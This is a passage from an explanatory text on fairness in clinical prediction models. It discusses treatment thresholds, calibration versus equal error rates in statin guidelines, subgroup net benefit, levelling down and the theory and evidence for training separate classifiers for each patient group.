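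In heart disease prevention, for example, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026), a summary of new US cholesterol guidance, reports that cholesterol-lowering drugs have shown benefit even at lower levels of risk in people aged 40 or over who have diabetes, HIV or moderate to severe kidney disease. These groups are defined by a diagnosis. To justify a separate threshold by sex or ethnicity in the same way, a hospital would need similar evidence that the treatment helps one group more, or harms it less, at the same risk.

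Even when the formula gives two groups the same threshold, the stakes can differ. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 100,000 people, half of them ill. In the high-benefit group, treatment raises an ill person's quality of life by 60 points on a 100-point scale, and a false alarm lowers a healthy person's by 4. In the low-benefit group the figures are 45 and 3. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 to 1 in both groups, so both have a threshold of 6.25%. The model finds 90% of ill people in the high-benefit group and 98% in the low-benefit group.

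Overall net benefit is higher with the model (0.4693) than with treating everyone (0.4667). But total quality of life, the sum of the two groups' averages, is slightly higher when everyone gets the treatment (183) than with the model (182.98). Net benefit gives every ill person found the same weight, although finding one is worth 60 points in one group and 45 in the other.

The model in this example also violates the calibration premise. It puts 54,000 people in the high-benefit group below the 6.25% threshold, but 5,000 of them, about 9%, are ill, so doctors should treat all 54,000. The best of the simple options is to treat everyone in the high-benefit group and use the model only in the other, for a total of 184.02. Analyzing each group separately would have revealed this. But subgroup results are often based on little data, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier advice from Vickers and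 others to start with the whole population and demand compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different groups.

The remaining premise, that the hospital should maximize total benefit, is a value judgment. It matters most when the hospital has too few places to treat everyone above the best threshold, because treating a patient from one group then means turning away a patient from another.

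### Statins and equal error rates

Researchers tested the argument on heart disease because US guidelines already tied treatment to fixed levels of risk. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advised doctors to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the Pooled Cohort Equations. They advised considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at a risk of 7.5% to 20%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. The original equations were decoupled in the strict sense, with separate models for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

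*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues, 2019) proposed building fairness constraints into models that predict this risk. Two 2022 studies involving some of the same researchers then examined how equal error rates would affect treatment decisions.

Foryciarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, used records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US studies. They trained an ordinary model with race and sex among its inputs and then recalibrated it separately for each of the four groups. They also trained versions with a penalty for differences between the groups' error rates. For each model, they estimated the real risk of patients whose score was exactly at a guideline threshold. Their results imply these figures for the whole population:

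| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guideline with the penalised model would start considering statins at a real risk of about 4%, and would not consider high-intensity treatment until the risk was about 44%. The penalty did bring the groups' false positive rates closer together at the lower threshold. It barely affected how well the model ranked patients, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the distorted risk estimates. The probability that a patient who went on to have a heart attack or stroke scored higher than one who did not was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model.

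Foryciarz told Stanford HAI in *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) that patients whose risk is overestimated may take a drug they do not need, and that doctors may fail to protect patients whose risk is underestimated.

Recalibration did not help everywhere. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the real risk was about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after it, although the estimates are very uncertain. The researchers set aside only 2,562 people for recalibrating all four groups, and few of them had a high risk. Correcting a score group by group therefore requires enough data from each group at the scores where doctors make decisions. Recalibration also widened the gaps in false negative rates between the groups, as one would expect if equal error rates and accurate risks conflict.

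Pfohl and colleagues used a much larger dataset, the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They trained an ordinary model on everybody, with race, ethnicity and sex among the inputs. They compared it with separate models for each group, and with models that penalised differences in performance between groups or concentrated on the group with the worst performance. They then calculated the net benefit of prescribing statins at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, both with the raw scores and after adjusting the threshold for any miscalibration they observed.

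With raw scores, some alternatives, including separate models, slightly improved net benefit for some groups. After the adjustment, no alternative beat the ordinary model for any group. The earlier gains came entirely from better calibration, which a developer can get more simply by recalibrating the ordinary model or moving its threshold.

In a further experiment, Pfohl and colleagues penalised the model for unequal error rates. Without the penalty, sensitivity and false positive rates were highest for Black patients, 13.6% of whom had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and lowest for Asian patients, 8.3% of whom did. A strong penalty nearly removed the gaps by pushing everyone's score towards the average. Scores were then too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients, and net benefit fell sharply in every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the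 lost net benefit but brought back the gaps in error rates. A mild penalty did little harm and slightly improved calibration, because the unpenalised model had overestimated risk.

The result is strong evidence for one disease under favourable conditions. The calculation assumes that a statin cuts every patient's risk by the same 27.5%, that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, and that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. The records did not cover the full ten years for more than 80% of the patients, so the researchers gave more weight to similar patients with complete records.

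The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023, have since superseded the Pooled Cohort Equations. They have separate versions for men and women but do not use race. According to *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*, the developers used data on more than 3 million adults and tested the equations on more than 3 million others. The 2026 US guideline adopted PREVENT with lower thresholds. Khan and Eaton report that treatment is now reasonable from a ten-year risk of 3% and recommended from 5%, with high-intensity statins from 10%.

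The lower thresholds partly offset PREVENT's lower scores. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a pocket summary, puts PREVENT's estimates about 40% to 50% below those of the old equations, so a threshold of 3% on the new score covers about as many adults as 5% did on the old one. The guideline also relies on trials in which the benefits of statins outweighed the harms at a risk of 3% or higher. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two sets of equations in 298,276 patients and found that the old ones substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were much closer to the actual risk.

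PREVENT is still not calibrated equally well for all groups. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 adults in Southern California. The predicted risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, was 0.84 times the observed risk among white adults, 1.18 times among Asian adults and 1.39 times among Korean adults. If these errors were the same at every level of risk, a score of 10% would mean a real risk of about 12% for a white adult and 7% for a Korean adult. A shared threshold would then correspond to a different real risk for each, and the remedy would be to recalibrate the score. The choice of groups also matters, because the figure for Asian adults as a whole hides much of the error for Korean adults.

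Using one threshold for everyone means comparing patients across groups, but developers usually check only how well a model ranks patients within each group. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose also checking how well it ranks pairs of patients from different groups. When they did this for PREVENT, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 68% to 63% for patients with public insurance and rose from 79% to 82% for those with private insurance. But the figure for public insurance was 83% under a version of the measure that ignored when the illness occurred. Different base rates can also affect these comparisons even when scores are perfectly calibrated, so a gap is a reason to check calibration but does not prove unfairness.

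### Comparing the benefit to each group

Net benefit is good for choosing between rules within one group but misleading for comparing groups. If the hospital tests nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although this policy hurts a group with many ill patients far more than a group with few. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore propose a measure that includes how healthy each group was to begin with:

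subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit.

The number λ is the fraction of the illness's harm that the treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group in which nobody is ill or needlessly treated has a value of 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated has a value of 0. Both λ and the threshold can differ between groups.

By this measure, a shared threshold greatly reduces the inequality in health between the groups, even though their error rates are unequal. Suppose λ is 0.6 in both groups. With no testing, A has a value of 0.47 and B has 0.71, because A has many more ill patients. A shared threshold of 0.25 raises A to 0.72 and B to 0.80, so the gap shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08. Group B has the lower sensitivity, but it is also the healthier group. Raising A's threshold to 0.9 and keeping B's at 0.5 makes the sensitivities nearly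 equal but leaves a health gap of 0.16, twice as large as under the shared threshold.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on two models built with UK Biobank, a large British health database. One predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people so that doctors could refer those with a risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme. With no programme, the subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 people for white patients and 9,380 for Asian patients. A model that used ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian patients, and their net benefit was 32 lower than with the model that used it. Separate models for each ethnicity, which also borrowed data from similar people in other groups, performed about as well as the single model that used ethnicity.

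Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by harming both white and Asian patients with needless referrals. Anyone who looked only at the gap would count this as progress.

The other model selected people for lung cancer scans. With enough scanners for everyone above the 1.5% threshold, one model with one threshold benefited people at every level of deprivation, and the most deprived fifth of the population gained most. The researchers then imagined that the health service could scan only 3% of people. It could give the most deprived fifth a lower threshold, but this would reduce the benefit to everyone else. Across the best available combinations of thresholds, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while the overall benefit varied by only 0.8. With a limit of 1%, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. A health service that gives priority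 to its worst-off patients could therefore reasonably choose separate thresholds when scans are scarce, even if the score is calibrated and the treatment works equally well for everyone.

The proposal requires judging how effective the treatment is, and small groups make the results uncertain. Only 2.1% of the people in the diabetes study were Asian and 1.6% were Black. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that the measure's totals can still mislead if untreated illness is much worse for one group, because the measure sets the difference between being healthy and being ill and untreated to one unit in every group.

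### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The most accurate way to equalise sensitivity in the example, raising A's threshold to 0.9, does this. A's net benefit falls from 0.400 to 0.260, while B's stays at 0.133. Patients in A with a 60% chance of being ill go untested, and the only gains are fewer needless tests in A and equal sensitivity in the two groups.

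Levelling down is still the least harmful way to make the sensitivities exactly equal if a missed illness counts as three times as bad as a needless test, rather than equally bad. Starting from a shared threshold of 0.25, it leaves B alone and withholds the test from all 200 patients in A who score 0.3 and about 19 of the 300 who score 0.6. This misses about 71 more ill patients in A and spares about 148 healthy ones a test. Raising B's sensitivity to A's level instead would mean testing about 390 patients in B with a score of 0.1, nine in ten of them healthy, and would do about three and a half times as much net harm.

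People who value equal error rates for their own sake can agree that the rule is worse for A and no better for B, and still hold that it is fairer. *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Holm, 2023) bases such a view on the philosopher John Broome's account, in which fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If ill patients in A and B have equally strong claims to a correct diagnosis, a rule that satisfies 96% of the claims in A and 83% in B is unfair to B, even if nobody could do better for B. Fairness on this view is one value among several, so a hospital can regard equal sensitivity as fairer and still reject it because too many ill patients would go undiagnosed.

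Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle concerns individuals' chances, which equal group rates do not equalise. In the example, an ill patient in B with a score of 0.1 has no chance of a test under a threshold of 0.25, while one with a score of 0.9 is certain to get it. Lowering A's sensitivity to match B's changes neither patient's chances. The objection is serious for anyone who defends equal error rates as fairness to each person, but it is compatible with the view that inequality between social groups is bad in itself, especially where past injustice helped to cause it.

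One can also reject equal error rates without accepting calibration as the definition of fairness. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that we should judge algorithms by the standards we apply to ordinary discrimination in the job market. It tentatively concludes that departures from calibration are sometimes acceptable when base rates differ, but not that equal error rates are the right standard instead.

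In medicine, the case for equal error rates is weakest where treating one patient takes nothing from another, because equality is then the only justification for the missed diagnoses in A. The hospital could instead require a minimum sensitivity in each group. A minimum of 90% would change nothing for A, but the hospital would have to test about 210 patients in B with a score of 0.1, of whom 21 are ill. If a missed case is three times as bad as a needless test, this would leave B worse off, lowering its net benefit from 0.153 to 0.111. To find more of B's ill patients without so many needless tests, the hospital needs a model that better separates them from the healthy ones.

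## A separate classifier for each group

If a model ranks group B's patients badly, changing the threshold will not help, but the hospital can train a separate model on group B's records. Dwork and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a shared classifier can lose, how to train separate classifiers while limiting differences between groups, and how to help a group with few records.

### One measurement with opposite meanings

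Suppose a laboratory value predicts an illness perfectly in two groups, A and B, but in opposite directions. Patients with a value above zero are ill in A and healthy in B, and the reverse holds for everyone else. Half of each group is ill, and A is larger.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives a positive decision when the total is high enough. If the group is not an input, the most accurate linear classifier tests everyone with a value above zero. It is right about every patient in A and wrong about every patient in B.

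Adding the group as an input does not solve the problem. This adds the same amount to the total of every patient in B, which has the same effect as giving B its own threshold, but the laboratory value still has the same weight in both groups. As long as high values count as a sign of illness, the hospital can do no better in B than to test everyone or no one, and either choice is wrong for half of the patients in B. No linear classifier is more than 50% accurate in both groups, whereas two separate classifiers make no errors.

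This limit depends on the type of model. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) note in the published version of *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* that training a separate linear classifier for each group is equivalent to training a single one that also has the product of the group and every other input. With those extra inputs, the laboratory value can have a positive weight in A and a negative one in B.

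### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues call a single classifier for all groups "coupled", even if it takes the group as an input. They define the cost of coupling for a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. It is the largest difference, across all possible populations, between the loss of the best single classifier in the family and the loss of the best set of separate classifiers from the same family. The loss is the average penalty for errors, which in the simplest case is the share of wrong decisions.

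For linear classifiers this cost is at least 1/4. The proof uses the exclusive or (XOR) pattern, in which the outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a test finding is either absent (0) or present (1), a patient's group is either A (0) or B (1), and the four kinds of patient below are equally common. A linear classifier tests a patient if w × finding + v × group + b is at least zero.

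| Group | Finding | Condition | Correct decision requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | absent | healthy | b < 0 |
| A | present | ill | w + b ≥ 0 |
| B | absent | ill | v + b ≥ 0 |
| B | present | healthy | w + v + b < 0 |

The two rows for A can both hold only if w is positive, and the two rows for B only if w is negative. Every linear classifier therefore misclassifies at least one of the four kinds of patient, or at least a quarter of the population. Separate classifiers get everyone right by testing the patients who have the finding in group A and those who don't in group B.

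An overall error rate of a quarter can include a much higher rate for one group. The hospital could get that overall rate by testing everyone in B but only the patients in A who have the finding. All the errors would then be in B, where half the decisions would be wrong.

Dwork and colleagues proved that something like this must happen whenever coupling increases the average loss. If separate classifiers reduce the average loss by some amount, at least one group's loss must fall by at least that much, because the overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses. Whichever single classifier the hospital picks, some group would be better served by another one in the same family.

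The same bound of 1/4 holds for linear regression with squared error, where the best single model for the XOR pattern predicts 1/2 for everyone. It also holds for decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, if the number of end points is limited. A single tree needs some of its questions to separate the groups, which leaves too few for the rest of the pattern. A tree of unlimited size has zero cost of coupling, because it can split patients by group first and then use a complete tree for each group.

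A high cost of coupling means that giving a simple model the sensitive attribute as an input may not be enough. But the cost of coupling describes the worst possible population, so a particular hospital might not gain from separate classifiers.

### Training apart and choosing together

If each group simply got its most accurate classifier, the results could violate a parity constraint. Dwork and colleagues therefore train the classifiers separately but choose among them jointly:

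1. For each group, the designer trains several candidate classifiers that give different numbers of positive decisions. In practice this usually means training one score and trying different thresholds.
2. The designer considers every combination of one candidate from each group, calculates a joint loss for it and keeps the combination with the lowest.

The joint loss is a formula that can include both errors and differences between the groups. Suppose two separately trained models gave groups A and B the scores in the running example. Each model then has five candidates.

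| Patients tested in A | Errors in A | Patients tested in B | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 530 | 0 | 290 |
| 300 | 290 | 100 | 210 |
| 600 | 230 | 200 | 190 |
| 800 | 310 | 500 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 470 | 1,000 | 710 |

There are 25 combinations. Suppose the hospital gives equal weight to the share of wrong decisions and to the gap between the shares of A and B that it tests. The most accurate combination tests 600 patients in A and 200 in B. Its joint loss is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.305. Testing 300 in A and 200 in B gives the lowest joint loss, 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.17. If the hospital put 95% of the weight on errors, it would choose the most accurate combination. Dwork and colleagues think it is good that designers must state these weights, because designers then have to say how much accuracy they would give up for equality.

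The search considers only the most accurate candidate for each number of positive decisions. This is enough in many cases because the two kinds of error rise and fall together once that number is fixed. Group B has 290 ill patients. If the hospital tests 200 people in B, missed patients always outnumber needless tests by 90, so a classifier that misses ten fewer ill patients also leads to ten fewer needless tests.

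Dwork and colleagues used this to prove that the search finds the lowest possible joint loss on the training data. For each classifier in the family's best combination, the group's list of candidates includes one with the same number of positive decisions and no more errors. Replacing the original classifiers with these candidates cannot raise the joint loss, as long as extra errors never lower it. The proof also assumes that the training method finds the most accurate candidates, which practical methods do only approximately.

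The search is quick for two groups, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as groups are added. With 1,000 patients in each group, there can be about a million combinations for two groups and a billion for three. If the designer fixes the number of positive decisions for each group in advance, no search is needed and one training run per group is enough.

### When more errors lower the loss

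Dwork and colleagues call a joint loss monotonic if extra errors in a group never lower it when the number of positive decisions in each group stays the same. The formula in the hospital example is monotonic because the gap between the shares of each group tested depends only on how many people in each group get the test. Formulas that penalise differences in error rates may not be monotonic.

Let e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> be the error rates of two groups, and let λ be the weight on the gap between them, from 0 to 1. One possible joint loss is

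(1 − λ)(e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>) + λ|e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>|.

Suppose one group has an error rate of 10% and the other has 30%. The hospital cannot improve the second group's classifier, but it could give the first group a worse one that also has an error rate of 30%.

| Weight on the gap | Loss with 10% and 30% | Loss with 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
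| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

At a weight of 0.75, tripling the first group's error rate lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.15. The formula is monotonic only if the weight is at most 1/2. The reason becomes clear when one rewrites it as

2λ × max(e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − 2λ)(e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>).

When λ is above 1/2, the total error has a negative coefficient, so extra errors in the better-served group lower the loss. At exactly 1/2, the loss depends only on the error rate of the worse-served group.

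Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who plans lessons to close the gap between two groups of pupils. If no plan can bring the weaker group up to the stronger group's level in one term, a teacher who puts too much weight on the gap will choose to teach the stronger group badly. They conclude that a good measure of unfairness can be a bad target. The gap in results may reveal a real injustice that began long before the class, but minimising the gap can lead to levelling down. They accept that some people may want levelling down where equal error rates matter most and a lottery seems better than any inequality.

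A strict requirement of equal sensitivity is not monotonic either. If a more accurate classifier for A finds more of A's ill patients with the same number of tests, A's sensitivity rises above B's and the pair no longer meets the requirement. A hospital can still run the search with this requirement, but the proof does not guarantee that the search will find the best pair.

### Borrowing records from other groups

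A classifier trained on few records may learn patterns that arose by chance. Dwork and colleagues address this with transfer learning, the use of data from a related problem to improve a model. They train each group's classifier on everyone's records but give the other groups' records less weight. An error on a patient from the group counts as 1, and an error on anyone else counts as θ, a number from 0 to 1. The classifier learns only from its own group when θ is 0 and gives every record equal weight when θ is 1.

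The best θ depends on the size of the group and on how well the same classifiers work in the other groups. Dwork and colleagues measure the second factor with a number, Δ. Suppose that replacing one classifier with another reduces the error rate in A by 5 percentage points. If Δ is 2 points, the same replacement reduces the error rate in B by between 3 and 7 points. Δ can be small even when the groups have very different error rates, as long as the better classifier for one group is usually the better one for the other.

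Suppose a group has n records and the others have N, and the designer chooses among M classifiers. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier's error rate in the group exceeds the lowest possible one by no more than

[√(2(n + θ²N) log(2M/δ)) + θNΔ] / (n + θN).

Both error rates are for classifiers that make the same number of positive decisions. The square root covers errors due to chance, which matter less with more records. The term with Δ covers errors due to learning from people who are different, and it matters more as θ rises.

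For example, suppose a group has 500 records, the other groups have 9,500, there are 1,000 possible classifiers, Δ is 10 percentage points and the guarantee holds with 90% probability. The limit on the extra errors is about 20 percentage points if the designer uses only the group's own records. It falls to about 14 points if all records count equally, and to a little over 13 if each record from another group counts a quarter as much as one of the group's own. In this example, using the other groups' records matters much more than the exact weight they get.

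A group should not borrow at all once n reaches (2/Δ²) log(2M/δ), about 2,000 records in this example, because the limit is then lowest at θ = 0. If the groups were more alike, with a Δ of 5 points, borrowing would help any group with fewer than about 8,000 records.

A hospital would rarely know Δ. Dwork and colleagues instead tried several values of θ in their experiments and kept the one that gave the best predictions on records they had set aside.

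### Tests on public data

Dwork and colleagues downloaded 47 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of data for machine learning, and analysed 45 after dropping a few in which a simple model made almost perfect predictions. Lacking real sensitive attributes, they used the first two-valued feature in each dataset that split the data into groups of at least 100. These stand-ins included an airline and the row of the white king on a chessboard.

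They compared three kinds of linear regression: one that ignored the stand-in attribute, one that took it as an input, and separate regressions for the two groups with borrowed data. The loss averaged the two groups' squared errors, so a small group counted as much as a large one. Separate regressions with borrowed data improved predictions on many datasets and worsened them on far fewer.

The borrowed data was important to this result. When each regression learned only from its own group, the single regression that took the attribute as an input did significantly better on several datasets. Even for linear regression, whose limits make it a good candidate for decoupling, the loss from training on less data could outweigh the gain from separate weights.

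The experiment shows that the method can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it would help real patient groups, because two groups of flights or chess positions may not differ in the way that men and women do.

In a smaller test, which they present only as an anecdote, Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise photographs of people in suits. The data included 462 photographs of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. They expected a single classifier to rank women higher if their clothes looked like men's suits. When the single and separate classifiers ranked women by how likely they were to be wearing a suit, eight women appeared in both top tens. One of the two women who appeared only in the single classifier's top ten wore a tuxedo. Adding gender as an input did not change that top ten. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate.

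Besides warning about misuse and the law, Dwork and colleagues point out that their method treats group membership as known. That information may be missing, and people may disagree about how to define the groups. The mathematics also doesn't determine how finely to divide people. If separate classifiers for women and men are a good idea, separate ones for older and younger women might be too, but each division leaves fewer records for each classifier to learn from.

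### When splitting helps most

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, asked which differences between groups make separate classifiers worthwhile. They defined the benefit of splitting as how much the higher of the two groups' losses falls when each group has its own best classifier instead of sharing the best group-blind one.

This differs from the cost of coupling in two ways. It uses a group-blind classifier as the baseline, whereas Dwork and colleagues let the single classifier use the group as an input. It also applies to one particular population, while the cost of coupling is the worst case over all populations.

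With unlimited data, the benefit of splitting is never negative, because neither group's loss can rise. A hospital could always keep the group-blind classifier for both groups, and it would switch to another classifier for one group only if that classifier had a lower loss on that group.

Separate classifiers help most when patients with the same measurements have different risks depending on their group, and the two groups have similar measurements. If risk didn't depend on group for patients with the same measurements, one classifier could give everybody the right score. If the groups had completely different measurements, a flexible group-blind classifier could distinguish them from the measurements alone and apply the right rule to each.

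Suppose all patients in groups A and B have identical measurements, but the risk is 20% in A and 60% in B. A group-blind classifier has to give everyone the same score. The best compromise is 40%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points in both groups. Separate classifiers give the exact risks, so the benefit of splitting is 20 points. Wang and colleagues proved that when two groups have the same distribution of measurements, the benefit is half the average difference in risk between patients from different groups with the same measurements. This holds when the loss is the average distance between the score and the real risk.

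Such a gain can barely change a model's overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues showed that the reduction in loss across the whole population is at most the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the average difference in risk within that group. If B made up 5% of patients in the example, the overall gain would be at most 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. A developer who checked only the overall figure might decide that separate classifiers were not worth the trouble.

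When the groups differ in both measurements and risks, the benefit of splitting depends on the type of classifier. Suppose a laboratory value is close to 90 for everyone in A, and those above 90 are ill. In B it is close to 110, and those below 110 are ill. A classifier with a single cut-off must get about half of one group wrong, so splitting has a benefit of 1/2. A classifier that can flag everyone between 90 and 110 as ill is almost perfect for both groups, so splitting adds almost nothing.

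Wang and colleagues conjecture that more flexible models generally have less to gain from splitting in such cases. They prove a version of this for a simple kind of neural network. When the groups' measurements hardly overlap, the possible benefit of splitting shrinks towards zero as the network grows, provided the ideal classifier is smooth enough for such a network to approximate.

### How many records splitting needs

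With limited data, separate classifiers can be worse than a group-blind one, because the smaller group's classifier may learn from chance patterns. Wang and colleagues derived limits on the benefit for this case. Their lower limit is

d/2 − v − 3e − u.

Here d is the share of patients on whom the two trained classifiers disagree, in whichever group that share is larger. v measures how different the groups' measurements are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and e is the average error rate on the training data. Finally, u allows for the limited amount of data. It grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records in the smaller group, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

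The formula shows which factors matter but is too conservative to guide most hospitals. For a linear classifier with ten inputs and 10,000 records in the smaller group, u is about 0.64 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. Since d/2 cannot exceed 0.5, the formula could not guarantee any benefit. Reducing u to 0.1 would take about 540,000 records in the smaller group. Wang and colleagues leave open exactly when splitting helps if data is limited.

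They also compared separate and group-blind classifiers on 40 OpenML datasets, again with stand-in attributes. Each group had at least 8,000 records, so that a lack of data would have little effect. They used logistic regression, a linear method for estimating probabilities, and then repeated the comparison with small decision trees. The results matched the theory:

- Where the best classifiers for the two groups were similar, splitting brought little benefit.
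- In two datasets the best classifiers were different and the groups had similar measurements. Both showed a large benefit.
- Where both the classifiers and the measurements differed, splitting always helped logistic regression noticeably, but in some datasets it did little for decision trees.

Only two of the 40 datasets met the conditions under which the theory guarantees a benefit. Dwork and colleagues' experiment had also used one of them, with the airline as the stand-in attribute. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining a benefit after the fact than for predicting one.

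A designer could estimate the benefit by training both kinds of classifier and comparing them, but this can be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues developed another method for a version of the benefit based on false positive and false negative rates. It uses one model to predict a person's group from the other measurements and a model for each group to predict the outcome. On simulated data, where they knew the true benefit, their method gave more accurate estimates than training and comparing the classifiers.

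### Separate models on patient records

Medical studies have found only occasional gains from separate models. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of hospital records to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They compared models trained on all patients to models trained separately for each group, with patients grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Most of the models were neural networks.

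Training a separate model for each group generally did not improve the predictions. The main exception was calibration for younger patients at Stanford's hospitals. Among patients aged 18 to 29, 0.69% died in hospital, and the shared model's risk estimates were wrong by an average of 0.63 percentage points. A separate model reduced this error by 0.30 points. The gain was similar for patients aged 30 to 44. For deaths in intensive care, the shared models did best for every group.

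This is roughly what the theory predicts. The shared models at Stanford had age, sex, race and ethnicity among their inputs, and a neural network can learn to treat the same measurement differently in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues caution that, because they focused on flexible models and large datasets, they may have missed benefits that would appear with simpler models or in smaller studies.

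The Stanford data also shows how quickly subdividing patients reduces the number of records in each group. It covers 212,140 patients, of whom about 4,500 died in hospital. Dividing the patients by two sexes, five categories of race and ethnicity and six age bands would create 60 groups, with an average of about 75 deaths in each. Groups in the youngest age band would average 17 deaths.

*Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities* (2026) varied how much of the data came from a smaller population and how differently that population's features related to the outcome. A shared model got worse for the smaller population when that population made up less of the data or when the relationship differed more. A separate model also got worse with less data, but the difference in the relationship did not affect it. Separate models can therefore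 help most when a group has plenty of records but its features relate to the outcome differently.

Results on medical images show a similar pattern. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a partly decoupled design. A neural network trained on patients from all groups turned each image into a set of features, and a separate linear classifier for each group used those features. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it.

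| Images | Groups | Everyone: pooled | Everyone: separate | Lowest group: pooled | Lowest group: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans for glaucoma | Sex | 81.6 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| Eye scans for glaucoma | Race | 82.6 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 82.3 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | 82.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 84.1 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
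| Skin lesions | Age | 84.1 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 73.7 |

Separate classifiers helped on the eye scans, where the racial groups were the same size and there were nearly as many women as men. They did slightly worse than the pooled classifier on the skin images, where the groups were unequal. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to this imbalance. That fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in disease and image type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size. Several of the differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

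*Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (2020) compared shared models, separate models and transfer learning for ethnic groups in cancer data. For groups with little data, shared and separate models both performed relatively poorly, and models that transferred what they had learned from larger groups did better. In the study's simulations, the gap in performance disappeared when every group had the same amount of data, even if the groups differed. The researchers conclude that the lasting remedy is to enrol more people from ethnic minorities in clinical studies.

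## Conditions under which no group is made worse off

Separate classifiers can harm a group with few records, so Ustun and colleagues proposed two conditions that a set of such classifiers should meet before use. The conditions apply the two principles of medical ethics that the researchers used to argue for decoupling. Beneficence, or doing one's best, requires the most accurate classifier for each group. Non-maleficence, or doing no harm, rules out a classifier that serves a group worse than a pooled one would.

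Neither principle requires equal error rates. In an invented example from the paper, two groups of about 600 people each have two yes-or-no features. The combinations of features that usually occur with the outcome in group A usually occur without it in group B. Separate classifiers have an error rate of about 33% in each group. A pooled classifier fits the pattern in A, which has slightly more records, and misclassifies about 67% of the people in B. Forcing the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, which leaves both worse off than separate classifiers would.

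### Rationality and envy-freeness

Let R<sub>z</sub>(h) be the error rate of classifier h in group z, measured over all the people it will be used on and not just the training data. The gain to group z from using h instead of h′ is

Δ<sub>z</sub>(h, h′) = R<sub>z</sub>(h′) − R<sub>z</sub>(h),

which is positive when h makes fewer errors. If h<sub>z</sub> is the classifier assigned to group z and h<sub>0</sub> is the pooled classifier, the two conditions are:

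- **Rationality:** Δ<sub>z</sub>(h<sub>z</sub>, h<sub>0</sub>) ≥ 0 for every group, so no group would do better with the pooled classifier.
- **Envy-freeness:** Δ<sub>z</sub>(h<sub>z</sub>, h<sub>z′</sub>) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups, so no group would do better with another group's classifier.

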